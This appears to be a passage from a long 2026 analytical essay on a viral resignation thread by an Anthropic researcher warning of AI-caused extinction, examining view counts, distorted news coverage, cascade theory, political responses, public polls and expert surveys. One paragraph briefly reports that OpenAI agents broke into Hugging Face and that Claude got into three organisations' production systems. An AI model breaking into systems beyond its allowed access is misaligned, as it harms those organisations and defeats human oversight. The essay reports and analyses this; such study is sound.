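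Politicians responded nearly as quickly. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" model development. Cove reports in *Anthropic researchers warn AI could 'kill all humans' within a decade* that Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican congresswoman, wanted a special session of Congress. Trahan, who had co-written the 2024 letter to Altman about contracts, now spoke of powerful models "breaking out of their labs". She responded to this second wave within days, after taking months to respond publicly to the first.

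### What X counts as a view

According to X's *About view counts*, X counts a view each time a logged-in user views a post, whether in the home feed, in search results or on a profile. Viewing a post on a computer and then on a phone counts as two views, and authors' views of their own posts also count. The published rule includes no minimum time on screen, so scrolling past a post may well be enough. Views of a post embedded in a news article don't count. X's help page had the same definition in April 2024, so the published rule did not change between Leike's thread and Coxon's.

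Views of Coxon's post grew fastest on the first night. About half had come in by Wednesday morning, when Harding, in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could ‘Kill Us All,’ Publicly Quits*, put the count at 86 million. Axios reported over 115 million later that day, and Forlini (2026) reported above 150 million by Thursday afternoon. A copy of the post embedded in Geudens (2026), *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, published on 12 September, shows 167 million. paddo recorded 169 million the next morning, and the copy in Osterhout (2026), *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, shows the same figure two days later. Growth had nearly stopped within a week.

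The figure of 6.1 million for Leike is much less certain. It comes from Lichtenberg, whose article ends with a note that Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool and that an editor verified the accuracy. Other outlets support his other counts. The American Bazaar also reported more than a million views for Sharma's resignation letter, and several outlets agree on the count for Coxon. paddo gives 6 million for Leike, but he cites Lichtenberg's article elsewhere in his post and may have taken the number from it.

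The comparison is therefore approximate. Coxon's post had 16 times as many views as Leike's based on the 100 million reported in the first days, 25 times based on 150 million, and 28 times based on 169 million. Even if Leike's true count were double the published one, the 169 million figure would still be about 14 times larger. The figure of 37 million for Hubinger's reply is even less certain, because it does not appear in the main news reports of that week.

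None of these numbers counts people. Huamani reported for the Associated Press that the post had "reached more than 100 million people overnight", and Lichtenberg at one point described the views as "over 100 million accounts". Only X could know how many accounts saw the post. If the average viewer saw it three times, 169 million views would be about 56 million people. But the view count leaves out everyone who heard about the thread from CNN or read it in a newspaper.

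A bigger problem is that the 169 million views are only for the first of Coxon's seven posts, since X counts views for each post separately. In that post he accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", but he did not write that AI could "kill us all" until the third. Many people must have read on to the third post or seen the line elsewhere, but the count does not measure how many people saw the extinction claim.

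### What changed on the way

Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" covered the next ten years. Coxon gave no percentage in his thread, and his deadline was "the end of the decade". The blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) took this to mean 2030, noted that this was its author's interpretation, and put the year in a headline. 2030 is a fair reading of Coxon's deadline, but Hubinger's ten-year period runs to 2036.

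The next day, the headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, merged the two statements. It has the wrong speaker and the wrong deadline, and it omits "more than". At a constant yearly risk, 10% over ten years would be about 4.4% by the end of 2030, so the headline more than doubles the estimated risk. The article's first sentence correctly attributes the estimate to Hubinger and includes his ten-year period, but people who saw only the headline in a feed would have missed this.

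More often, writers cut the beginning off Coxon's sentence. Coxon was reporting what AI developers believe, but Harding's opening sentence presents this as fact, describing him as "sharing that the product 'could kill us all by the end of the decade'". Cove's headline keeps Hubinger's deadline but leaves out his probability. The Next Web reported that Christiano had added that most people could die, but left out his condition that superintelligence is built without better alignment. Zeteo reported that Hinton had called 10% a reasonable estimate, but his words were "not unreasonable".

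Some coverage also got people's jobs wrong. The Next Web called Hubinger "a serving executive", although he leads a research team. Briefly called him a former employee, presumably confusing him with Coxon, and so left out the most remarkable thing about his reply, which was that it came from a current employee. In February, NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* had similarly overstated the role of Sharma, who led the safeguards research team. paddo cites Fortune for the claim that both Marks and Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", but in Lichtenberg's article there, only Benton uses the phrase.

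Newport changed the meaning the most, and did so deliberately. He wrote in his headline that Anthropic "threatened" to kill billions of people, although Hubinger was describing something he fears and is trying to prevent. *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) is a stranger case. It is an entry in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and it includes an AI-written summary and a section on why the monitor labelled the resignation "an incident or hazard". A researcher who counted such entries to see whether AI was becoming more dangerous would count a warning about harm alongside actual harm.

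Most of these changes made the warning sound more certain or more official. Objections spread less widely. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied to Coxon that he was surprised at such a definitive conclusion "after six weeks on the job", though Coxon disputed the six weeks. The copy of Bremmer's reply in Osterhout's article shows 20,300 views, and Coxon's post had about 8,000 times as many. Replies nearly always get fewer views than the posts above them, so the gap isn't proof of bias.

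### How repetition makes a claim convincing

Kuran, an economist, and Sunstein, a legal scholar, built their idea of an availability cascade on a well-known habit of mind. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of it. The process goes roughly like this:

1. Somebody states a danger in a memorable way.
2. Others repeat it, so it comes to mind more easily and seems more likely.
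3. Some of the people it has convinced repeat it in turn, which gives newspapers and politicians a reason to discuss it.
4. Doubters begin to worry about looking callous or foolish and keep quiet, so the agreement looks wider than it is.

Misattribution can speed this up. Only Hubinger offered 10% as his own estimate that week, but someone who saw his reply, Chen's headline and a clip of Hinton on Newsnight might think that three experts had each arrived at the figure.

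An information cascade can happen without this quirk of memory, even among people who reason perfectly well. Suppose a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary, and each person has a private clue that is right 70% of the time. They announce their opinions one after another, and each person hears the earlier opinions but can't see the clues behind them.

The first person announces what her own clue suggests. We assume the second does the same, even when his clue conflicts with her announcement. If both say "real", the third person should agree whatever his own clue suggests, because their two clues outweigh his one. The fourth person knows this, so she learns nothing from the third person's announcement and faces the same choice. Everyone after her also says "real", so a million announcements contain only as much evidence as the first two.

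If the first two people disagree, their clues cancel out and the process starts again with the next pair. Both members of a pair are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. The crowd therefore settles on the right answer in 49 of every 58 cases, or about 84%, and on the wrong one in the other 16%.

This is why calling the alarm a cascade does not refute it. In the example, the crowd is right more often than any single member would be. But its size is not further evidence, because people who join late are only copying others. The same holds for an availability cascade. Finding out whether the claim is true requires examining the reasons of the people who first raised the alarm.

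The researchers who backed Coxon may already have agreed privately, rather than copying others. According to paddo, Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a preference cascade, in which people start to admit a belief they already hold once enough others have. If that is what happened, the endorsements are more informative than copied opinions would be, because the researchers had formed their views before September. This explanation fits Zeteo's impression that they wrote as if they had been holding it in. But a preference cascade can also hide disagreement, since an Anthropic researcher who privately thought Coxon was talking nonsense had little reason to post that during the same week.

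### Why this thread and not the others

Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's, and The Next Web also thought the argument did not set the week apart. I expect anyone who reads the two threads together to disagree. Leike never mentioned extinction. Sharma's letter, the other common comparison, was about many crises and referred to the poets Rilke and William Stafford. In the first few lines of the thread, Coxon accused two famous companies of gambling with everybody's lives. Researchers could test how much the wording mattered by showing all three texts, without names or dates, to people who have not seen them and asking which they would share.

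paddo's explanation is that "the building confirmed it". Axios agrees that Hubinger's backing made the warning "vastly more explosive". Hubinger certainly replied early enough to have had a large effect. But the heads of three frontier labs had signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and more than a thousand lab employees had signed the milder July letter, without a reaction on this scale. Endorsement by senior people can't be sufficient, then, though it may have mattered more coming from someone who also admitted that his employer had no plan. Amodei's agreement came too late to explain the views, because the count was already at 169 million on the day he spoke to CNN.

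X's own records could largely settle whether Hubinger's reply drove the spread. If it did, new views per minute should have jumped after he posted it, and many viewers should have arrived through his post. The public counts are too coarse to show either. The earliest of them, Harding's figure of 86 million, came after Hubinger had replied.

Recent incidents had also made the warning easier to believe. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude got into the production systems of three organisations after a mistake in an outside company's test environment gave it internet access. According to Chen, Anthropic said Claude had not tried to escape or copy itself out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) connected the alarm to incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Leike and Sharma had posted before any of these incidents. However, the July staff letter came a week after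 OpenAI's disclosure and did not set off similar alarm. A fair test of the incidents' effect would compare how posts about AI risk from the same accounts did in the months before and after July.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on anger about the data centres that AI companies need. He argues that this anger had widened the Overton window, the range of opinions a politician can safely express at a given time. Several polls found that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. Local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had moved to pause or restrict construction.

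Axios adds that Americans were souring on AI over jobs and power bills long before extinction became a mainstream subject. This could explain why politicians responded so fast, since they could see that many voters already disliked the companies. I find it less convincing as an explanation of how many views the thread got, because people all over the world use X, and those in countries without data-centre disputes had no reason to blame AI for their electricity bills. If X published the views by country, we could check whether they were concentrated in places with such disputes. It would also help to know whether the people who shared the thread had already been posting about data centres or layoffs.

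Torres (2026), a critic of the movements that worry about superintelligence, offers a less friendly explanation in *AI Safety, Explained*, pointing to what "appears to be a coordinated effort" to publicise the resignation. The Journal's exclusive and the quick shares from policy accounts show that there was planning, which probably helped the thread start fast. But campaigners often plan publicity, and very little of what they promote gets 169 million views. To show that coordination caused the thread to spread so widely, Torres would need evidence that the accounts involved produced a large share of the early traffic.

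The remaining explanation is luck. Lichtenberg points out that cascades often begin with something arbitrary, such as the timing of an algorithm or which accounts happen to share a post first. Popularity online is also extremely uneven. If doubling a given number of views halves the number of comparable posts that reach it, the most popular post would have at least 28 times the views of the runner-up about one time in 28. Luck alone could therefore produce the gap between Coxon and Leike, but that would be fairly unusual.

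Coxon's post had about one repost for every 1,030 views, whereas Sharma's had about one for every 200 in its first two days. This suggests, though only weakly, that ordinary sharing accounts for less of Coxon's reach than of Sharma's. X's recommendation system, very large accounts and links from news stories could all have shown Coxon's post to people with no particular interest in the subject, who would be less likely to repost it. The post may have been lucky, or the algorithm may have picked up a news event because people were already talking about it.

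The most likely explanation, on this evidence, is that blunt wording and the summer's incidents made a large audience possible and Hubinger's quick reply made it larger. Nobody can yet say how much each contributed, because there is only one Coxon thread and all of these conditions were present at once.

### What politicians and companies did next

Some reactions refer to the thread directly. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop". He described Coxon's message as all the fears coalescing in one well-written tweet, and thought that the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with government could reduce the harms. Michael was not a neutral observer of Anthropic, because the Pentagon was fighting the company in court over limits on military use of its models.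 He said the same day that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work elsewhere.

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wrote on X that Anthropic's share sale must wait until someone could investigate "the claims of the whistleblower". Coxon had not accused the company of hiding anything, so it is unclear what an investigator would have looked for. Anthropic declined to comment on the post and then filed publicly for its listing on 26 October, Fortune reported.

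The proposals in Congress are less clearly a result of the thread. Trahan used it to promote the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill for oversight of advanced models. Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development, but paddo notes that he was already drafting it. The thread gave him an audience and perhaps some allies. Showing that it changed the law would require finding a legislator who opposed such a bill on 7 September, supported it afterwards, and cited the thread as the reason.

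On 14 September, six days after the thread, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 29 September, he and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six companies, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. By November Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", though he also told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

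The accord's name is misleading, because its commitments cover the ordinary products of existing companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains that an executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI of any kind. Hubinger had used the word in its usual, much narrower sense.

The accord came only three weeks after the thread, but the government already had a voluntary review framework in August, before Coxon resigned, and the July break-ins had given it a more concrete reason to act. Trump's "hoax" remark, made between the two, suggests that the thread had not persuaded him. Officials' drafts from August and early September would show whether they added or strengthened anything after the 8th. Without those drafts, one can conclude only that the thread increased the pressure on a process that was already under way.

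On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said it had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. The same day, OpenAI's Altman and Brockman proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. Either announcement would have been surprising in May 2024, when Altman and Brockman told Leike it was fine if safety work delayed a release.

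Amodei had signed the July letter about pacing before Coxon posted. The November announcement followed up on his September essay, which had echoed Coxon, so it is plausible that Coxon had some influence on it. Yet Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research at Anthropic continued during it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group now led by Kokotajlo, estimated that the pause in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

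## What polls and experiments show about public belief

Nearly half of American adults were worried about AI wiping out humanity more than a year before Leike resigned. On 3 April 2023, the online polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would bring about "the end of the human race". Of these, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%.

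YouGov has since repeated the question several times in almost the same words. These polls are the best guide to whether either wave of alarm changed people's minds, because the polls that made headlines in September 2026 each worded the question differently.

### The same question since 2023

The last column gives the share of people in the same survey who expected AI's effects on society to be negative, where YouGov reported it.

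| Interviews | People asked | Concerned about extinction | Expect AI to be bad for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% | – |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% | – |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% | – |
| 14–18 March 2024 | 1,073 | 39% | 42% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% | 34% |
| March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% | 40% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% | 47% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% | 46% |

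The surveys of about 1,100 people each have a margin of error of roughly four points, so a difference between two of them is unlikely to be chance only if it is nearly six points or more. By that standard, the fall in concern between April 2023 and late 2024 was real, and so was the recovery by April 2026. Smaller changes, such as the one to 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023), could be noise.

The resignations of May 2024 had no visible effect on public concern. YouGov (2024) found 39% of respondents concerned two months before Leike's thread, and a later YouGov poll found 36% about six months after it. Given the margins of error, a lasting rise of more than about three points is unlikely. Concern may have jumped in June and faded by the end of November, but nobody asked the question between the two polls.

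The April 2023 figure may have been unusually high. The open letter calling for a six-month pause was recent news, and YouGov had mentioned its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity" just before asking about extinction. After people complained online, YouGov ran a second survey within days. It first asked about the end of humanity from any cause, moved the pause question after the one on extinction, listed AI alongside eight other dangers, and let people answer that extinction by AI was impossible, which one in ten did. The total was 46% again, so the earlier questions had probably not raised it much, but the second survey could not remove the effect of that spring's news.

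Concern then rose by nine points between late 2024 and April 2026, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before Coxon was known outside the industry. YouGov (2025) recorded six of those points between March and June 2025, when concern rose from 37% to 43% without any resignation like Leike's or Coxon's. The March figure probably comes from YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of 5–7 March.

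A more mundane explanation is that the question may partly measure how people feel about AI that month. Someone angry about chatbots in schools, for example, could express that anger by telling a pollster that AI might end the human race. As the last column of the table shows, concern about extinction was lowest when people were least gloomy about AI in general and highest in the two surveys where they were gloomiest, though five surveys are too few to prove much.

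### Did September 2026 move anyone?

YouGov's April 2026 tables, *AI* (2026), give the last national figures before Coxon's thread, with 45% concerned, 38% not concerned and 18% not sure. By mid-September, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that 61% of liberals were concerned, up from 42% in 2023. Among conservatives, the figure was 44%, compared with 45% in 2023.

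Liberals make up between a quarter and a third of American adults, so their change alone would add five or six points to the 2023 total. If no other group had changed, the national figure would now be a little above 50%, about six points higher than in April. This rough estimate depends on what happened among moderates. A comparison with 2023 also can't separate the effects of the thread, the July break-ins and the previous year's slow rise.

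Part of the political gap existed before the thread. In February and March 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. In a poll on 18–21 September about AI's risks in general, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). If that gap keeps growing, answers to the extinction question may come to reflect people's party more than their view of AI.

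There is also some evidence that the September alarm changed little. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, repeated a question from March about whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. It found that 53% expected more harm, which Quinnipiac described as little changed. The question didn't ask about extinction, but if the public had just become terrified of AI, answers to it would probably have shifted too.

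### The headline polls

Four other polls supplied most of the striking percentages:

| Poll | Interviews | People asked | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo and YouGov | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely AI is to destroy humanity | 53% likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely humanity is to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
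| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How big the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac | released 30 September 2026 | adults nationwide | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

Public First, a London polling company, began interviewing for Politico five days after Coxon posted. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate one, and 22% a very small risk or none. The margin of error was 2.2 points.

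News coverage made the poll results sound more emotional than they were. Public First had asked people to judge a risk, but Common Dreams' headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), described their answers as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) described them as terror. The largest group among the 63% rated the risk "moderate". Excluding that group leaves 37% of respondents, which is not a majority.

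The 17% of Americans who answered "almost certain" gave a far more pessimistic answer than Hubinger's estimate, or even Kokotajlo's 70%. Many of them seem much more likely to have been expressing strong dislike or dread than estimating a probability.

Quinnipiac's 73% was the highest figure of the month, and it came from the mildest statement. People only had to be somewhat concerned that *future* systems *could potentially threaten* human survival. That possibility is hard to rule out, and many sceptics quoted in this debate could say yes to it. Even so, 25% were not concerned. Those who were concerned did not necessarily have rogue AI in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

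In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, most Americans were worried that AI acting by itself would harm people. But harming people includes events far less severe than killing everyone, such as a single agent shutting down a hospital's computers.

Much of the very large audience that Coxon and Hubinger reached already claimed to believe what they said. Eleven months before the thread, a majority in the Yahoo poll, covered by Android Central (2025), thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity one day. In April 2023, 44% had told YouGov that AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity.

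### Why the percentages differ

Most of the difference between the four polls must come from how the pollsters asked and whom they asked. The polls' figures for belief went from 53% in October 2025 to 27% in June 2026, then to more than double that by September. When YouGov repeated its own question, the figure rose only from 43% in June 2025 to 45% in April 2026.

Hubinger, whose estimate started the alarm, is obviously concerned, so he would count toward Quinnipiac's 73%. He would surely call the risk at least moderate, which would put him in Politico's 63%. But if by "more than 10%" he meant, say, 15%, he would have to tell The Argument that extinction was unlikely, which would put him among the 73% of voters in that poll who did not call it likely.

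"Concerned" is the vaguest of these words because it mixes up how probable something is with how bad it would be. A person who thinks there's a one in a thousand chance that AI kills everyone can reasonably be very concerned, since their children would die too. "Moderate risk" has no agreed size. "Likely" should mean a chance of more than half, but "somewhat likely" is less clear, and pollsters usually count it as likely.

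The questions also describe different events. "Destroy humanity" could mean that civilisation has collapsed but some people survive, or even that people have stopped thinking for themselves. "Extinct" has a narrower meaning, which may partly explain why The Argument's figure is half of Yahoo's. The difference in samples may also contribute, since The Argument asked registered voters and Yahoo asked all adults.

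Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. Public First gave people two options, and 48% said that AI was already "good enough" and that developers should pause, while 31% wanted them to carry on. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over carrying on seem to want something in between.

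Small changes in wording can make little difference, though. In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it mentioned the technology leaders' letter, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. Each group had only about 330 people, so the test could have missed a difference of a few points, but it rules out a large one. Asking about a different event or offering a different answer scale changes the result far more than adding an argument does.

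### Opinions made on the spot

People will also answer questions they have never thought about. In the same April 2023 survey, 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, 53% about a pandemic doing so and 66% about nuclear weapons, yet only 43% were concerned about the human race ending at all. Settled beliefs wouldn't produce these numbers, because anyone worried about a pandemic ending the human race should also be worried about the human race ending. A named cause gives people something to picture, and YouGov attributes the inconsistency to the conjunction fallacy, the habit of finding a detailed story more believable than the bare event it contains.

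The Yahoo poll has a similar puzzle. 61% thought it likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", and 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, so at least 14% of the sample must have called both likely. These people may have been thinking of a dictator with killer drones, which is consistent with both answers. But they can't have been thinking of the danger Coxon and Hubinger were warning about, because it requires a system much smarter than people.

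Six months later, 54% told YouGov that AI was already more intelligent than people or was at least somewhat likely to become so. I suspect the difference arose because people tend to go along with whatever a pollster suggests, though many Americans may have changed their minds over the winter.

In another example, people reported less concern about a broad category than about specific things in it. YouGov found that 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, and a few weeks later 45% were concerned that AI would. AI is a technology, so the first number should be at least as large as the second, though the gap is small enough to be chance. The gap is larger for nuclear weapons, which are also a technology and worried two thirds of people in 2023. Presumably few people think of nuclear weapons during a survey about phones and privacy.

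Far fewer people pick AI when they have to choose between dangers. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (August 2025), 1,128 people could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid. Only 16% chose robots or AI, though six weeks earlier 43% had said they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Democrats picked AI less often than Republicans (12% versus 18%), perhaps because 56% of Democrats used one of their three picks on climate change.

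The answers are still informative. Two surveys in April 2023 both found 46% of people concerned, despite quite different conditions, and some patterns are hard to explain as random replies. In the second survey, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about extinction by AI, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Ignorance of AI doesn't explain the worry either. Concern was higher among people who often used AI tools (63%) than among those who never did (37%), and in late 2024 people who said they knew a great deal about AI were more worried than average. Age may explain some of this pattern, since young people use AI more.

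### Believing it and ranking it

The Argument, an American magazine, asked voters about their beliefs and priorities. Its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought extinction likely, while only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI.

Voters who thought AI would probably wipe out humanity were barely more likely than others to consider it a priority. If 27% of voters held this belief and 25% held it without ranking AI among their top two issues, only about 2% both held it and ranked AI that highly. That is roughly 7% of those who held the belief, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else.

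It would be too harsh to say that these voters don't care about extinction. A voter who can't pay the rent may sensibly put prices first, particularly if they expect extinction to be a century away or doubt that politicians could prevent it. But people who truly expected AI to kill their families soon would behave differently from these voters. The belief is probably shallow for most people who say they expect extinction, in that they agree with it when asked and then don't think about it for the rest of the day.

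Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at the magazine, thinks such opinions can harden quickly once a danger becomes real. He compares this to abortion, where polls barely showed how much the end of Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights across the US, would hurt Republicans until it happened. The Argument interviewed voters before the July break-ins and Coxon's thread, so its 6% figure may be out of date. Asking the same two questions again would show whether the September alarm turned a vague belief into something people vote on, which matters more to politicians than whether 63% or 73% of respondents agree with a statement about risk.

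Disbelief in the warnings doesn't seem to be holding people back. About half of the people in the Politico poll thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought those leaders were trying to make their products look powerful. Yet 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Do extinction headlines distract people?

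Critics were already complaining in 2024 that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the US and Britain. They registered their plans in advance so that they could not pick a convenient analysis afterwards. Some participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, others about its immediate harms to society, and others about its benefits. The researchers then measured how worried people were about both kinds of danger. Because participants were assigned to the groups at random, differences between the groups should come from the headlines.

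Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. Whatever they had read, they were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

YouGov's surveys suggest that concern about AI causing human extinction has not displaced concern about deepfakes (fake video and audio). Between March 2025 and April 2026, total concern about extinction rose by eight points, and the share of Americans who were very concerned about misleading deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%. In April 2026, 45% were very concerned about AI replacing human jobs and 18% about AI ending the human race.

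The experiments also show that extinction headlines can shift opinion, at least for a few minutes, which is the first step in an availability cascade. But a few headlines in an online survey are much weaker exposure than people had in September 2026, when they saw the warning on X and television and heard it from friends over several days, with staff of the AI companies vouching for it. That much repetition could make the effect larger, or people could get bored. Hoes and Gilardi did not test how long the effect lasts, and YouGov's figures from 2024 suggest that it can disappear within months.

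Another limit is that an experiment on ordinary readers can't show what journalists, funders and lawmakers neglect, and many people who make the distraction argument are thinking of those groups. A person can become more worried about extinction and stay just as worried about deepfakes, but newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time.

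## Surveys and forecasting tournaments among experts

Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" was less unusual among AI researchers than the reaction to it suggested. In a large survey in October 2023, nearly three years earlier, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But every version of the question also covered disasters that people could survive, and none had a ten-year deadline.

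AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey and released the results in January 2024. It invited about 20,000 people, everyone it could contact who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025, according to *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), in which the survey's lead researcher defends its methods. The figures people cite are therefore from 2023.

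### Four versions of the question

AI Impacts told every respondent to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist one day. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts also asked each person one of three questions, chosen at random, that dealt more directly with the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

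| What people estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

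The medians are much lower than the means because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. If ten people answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.3%. These invented answers have nearly the same median, mean and spread as the real ones in the second row. The two highest answers account for almost three quarters of the mean. If both were 11% instead, the mean would fall to 6.5% and the median would stay at 5%.

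According to headlines in January 2024, researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. That figure was the median, which doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. The mean is more useful to someone who doesn't know which researchers to believe and so weights them equally.

The answers also contradict each other. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the outcome in the third row can't be more probable than the one in the second, but its median and mean are both higher. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2022. Researchers seem to find a specific danger more believable than the broader one that includes it, as YouGov's respondents did with pandemics.

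The question in the first row produced the lowest mean, even though it assumes that machines will outdo people at everything, which should raise the risk. Perhaps people assign more probability to good outcomes when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes.

Between the survey's 2022 and 2023 rounds, Hinton left Google and the heads of the labs signed the one-sentence statement. These events don't seem to have made researchers more worried. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in the October 2025 journal version that the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%, while the medians on the direct questions did not change.

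Nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction alone. Grace accepts that the share may be low, since some respondents wrote about other disasters and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those than about extinction. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. About 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research, but 70% wanted society to prioritize safety research more.

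### Did the worried answer more often?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the survey questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that few respondents would have done a careful risk analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed to money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and considers AI one of the gravest dangers.

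AI Impacts tried to avoid attracting a disproportionate number of worried respondents. Its invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and it offered payment. About 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few can have quit on seeing the word "extinction". Women took part at about two thirds of the usual rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia also took part less often, and they gave higher estimates of risk.

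A stronger reply for Grace is that people who had thought only a little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so committed activists cannot have produced that figure. But this supports Dietterich's other complaint, because if people who have barely considered the subject give the same number as everyone else, the number may not reflect much careful analysis.

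Even if everyone who ignored the survey invitation would have answered 0%, about 7% of the field would still have given AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or something similar. The true share is certainly higher, but 7% is enough to refute the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously.

### The 3% who worry about it most

A month after Leike's resignation, researchers at University College London (UCL) began a survey that asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, sorted 3,718 answers into categories. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

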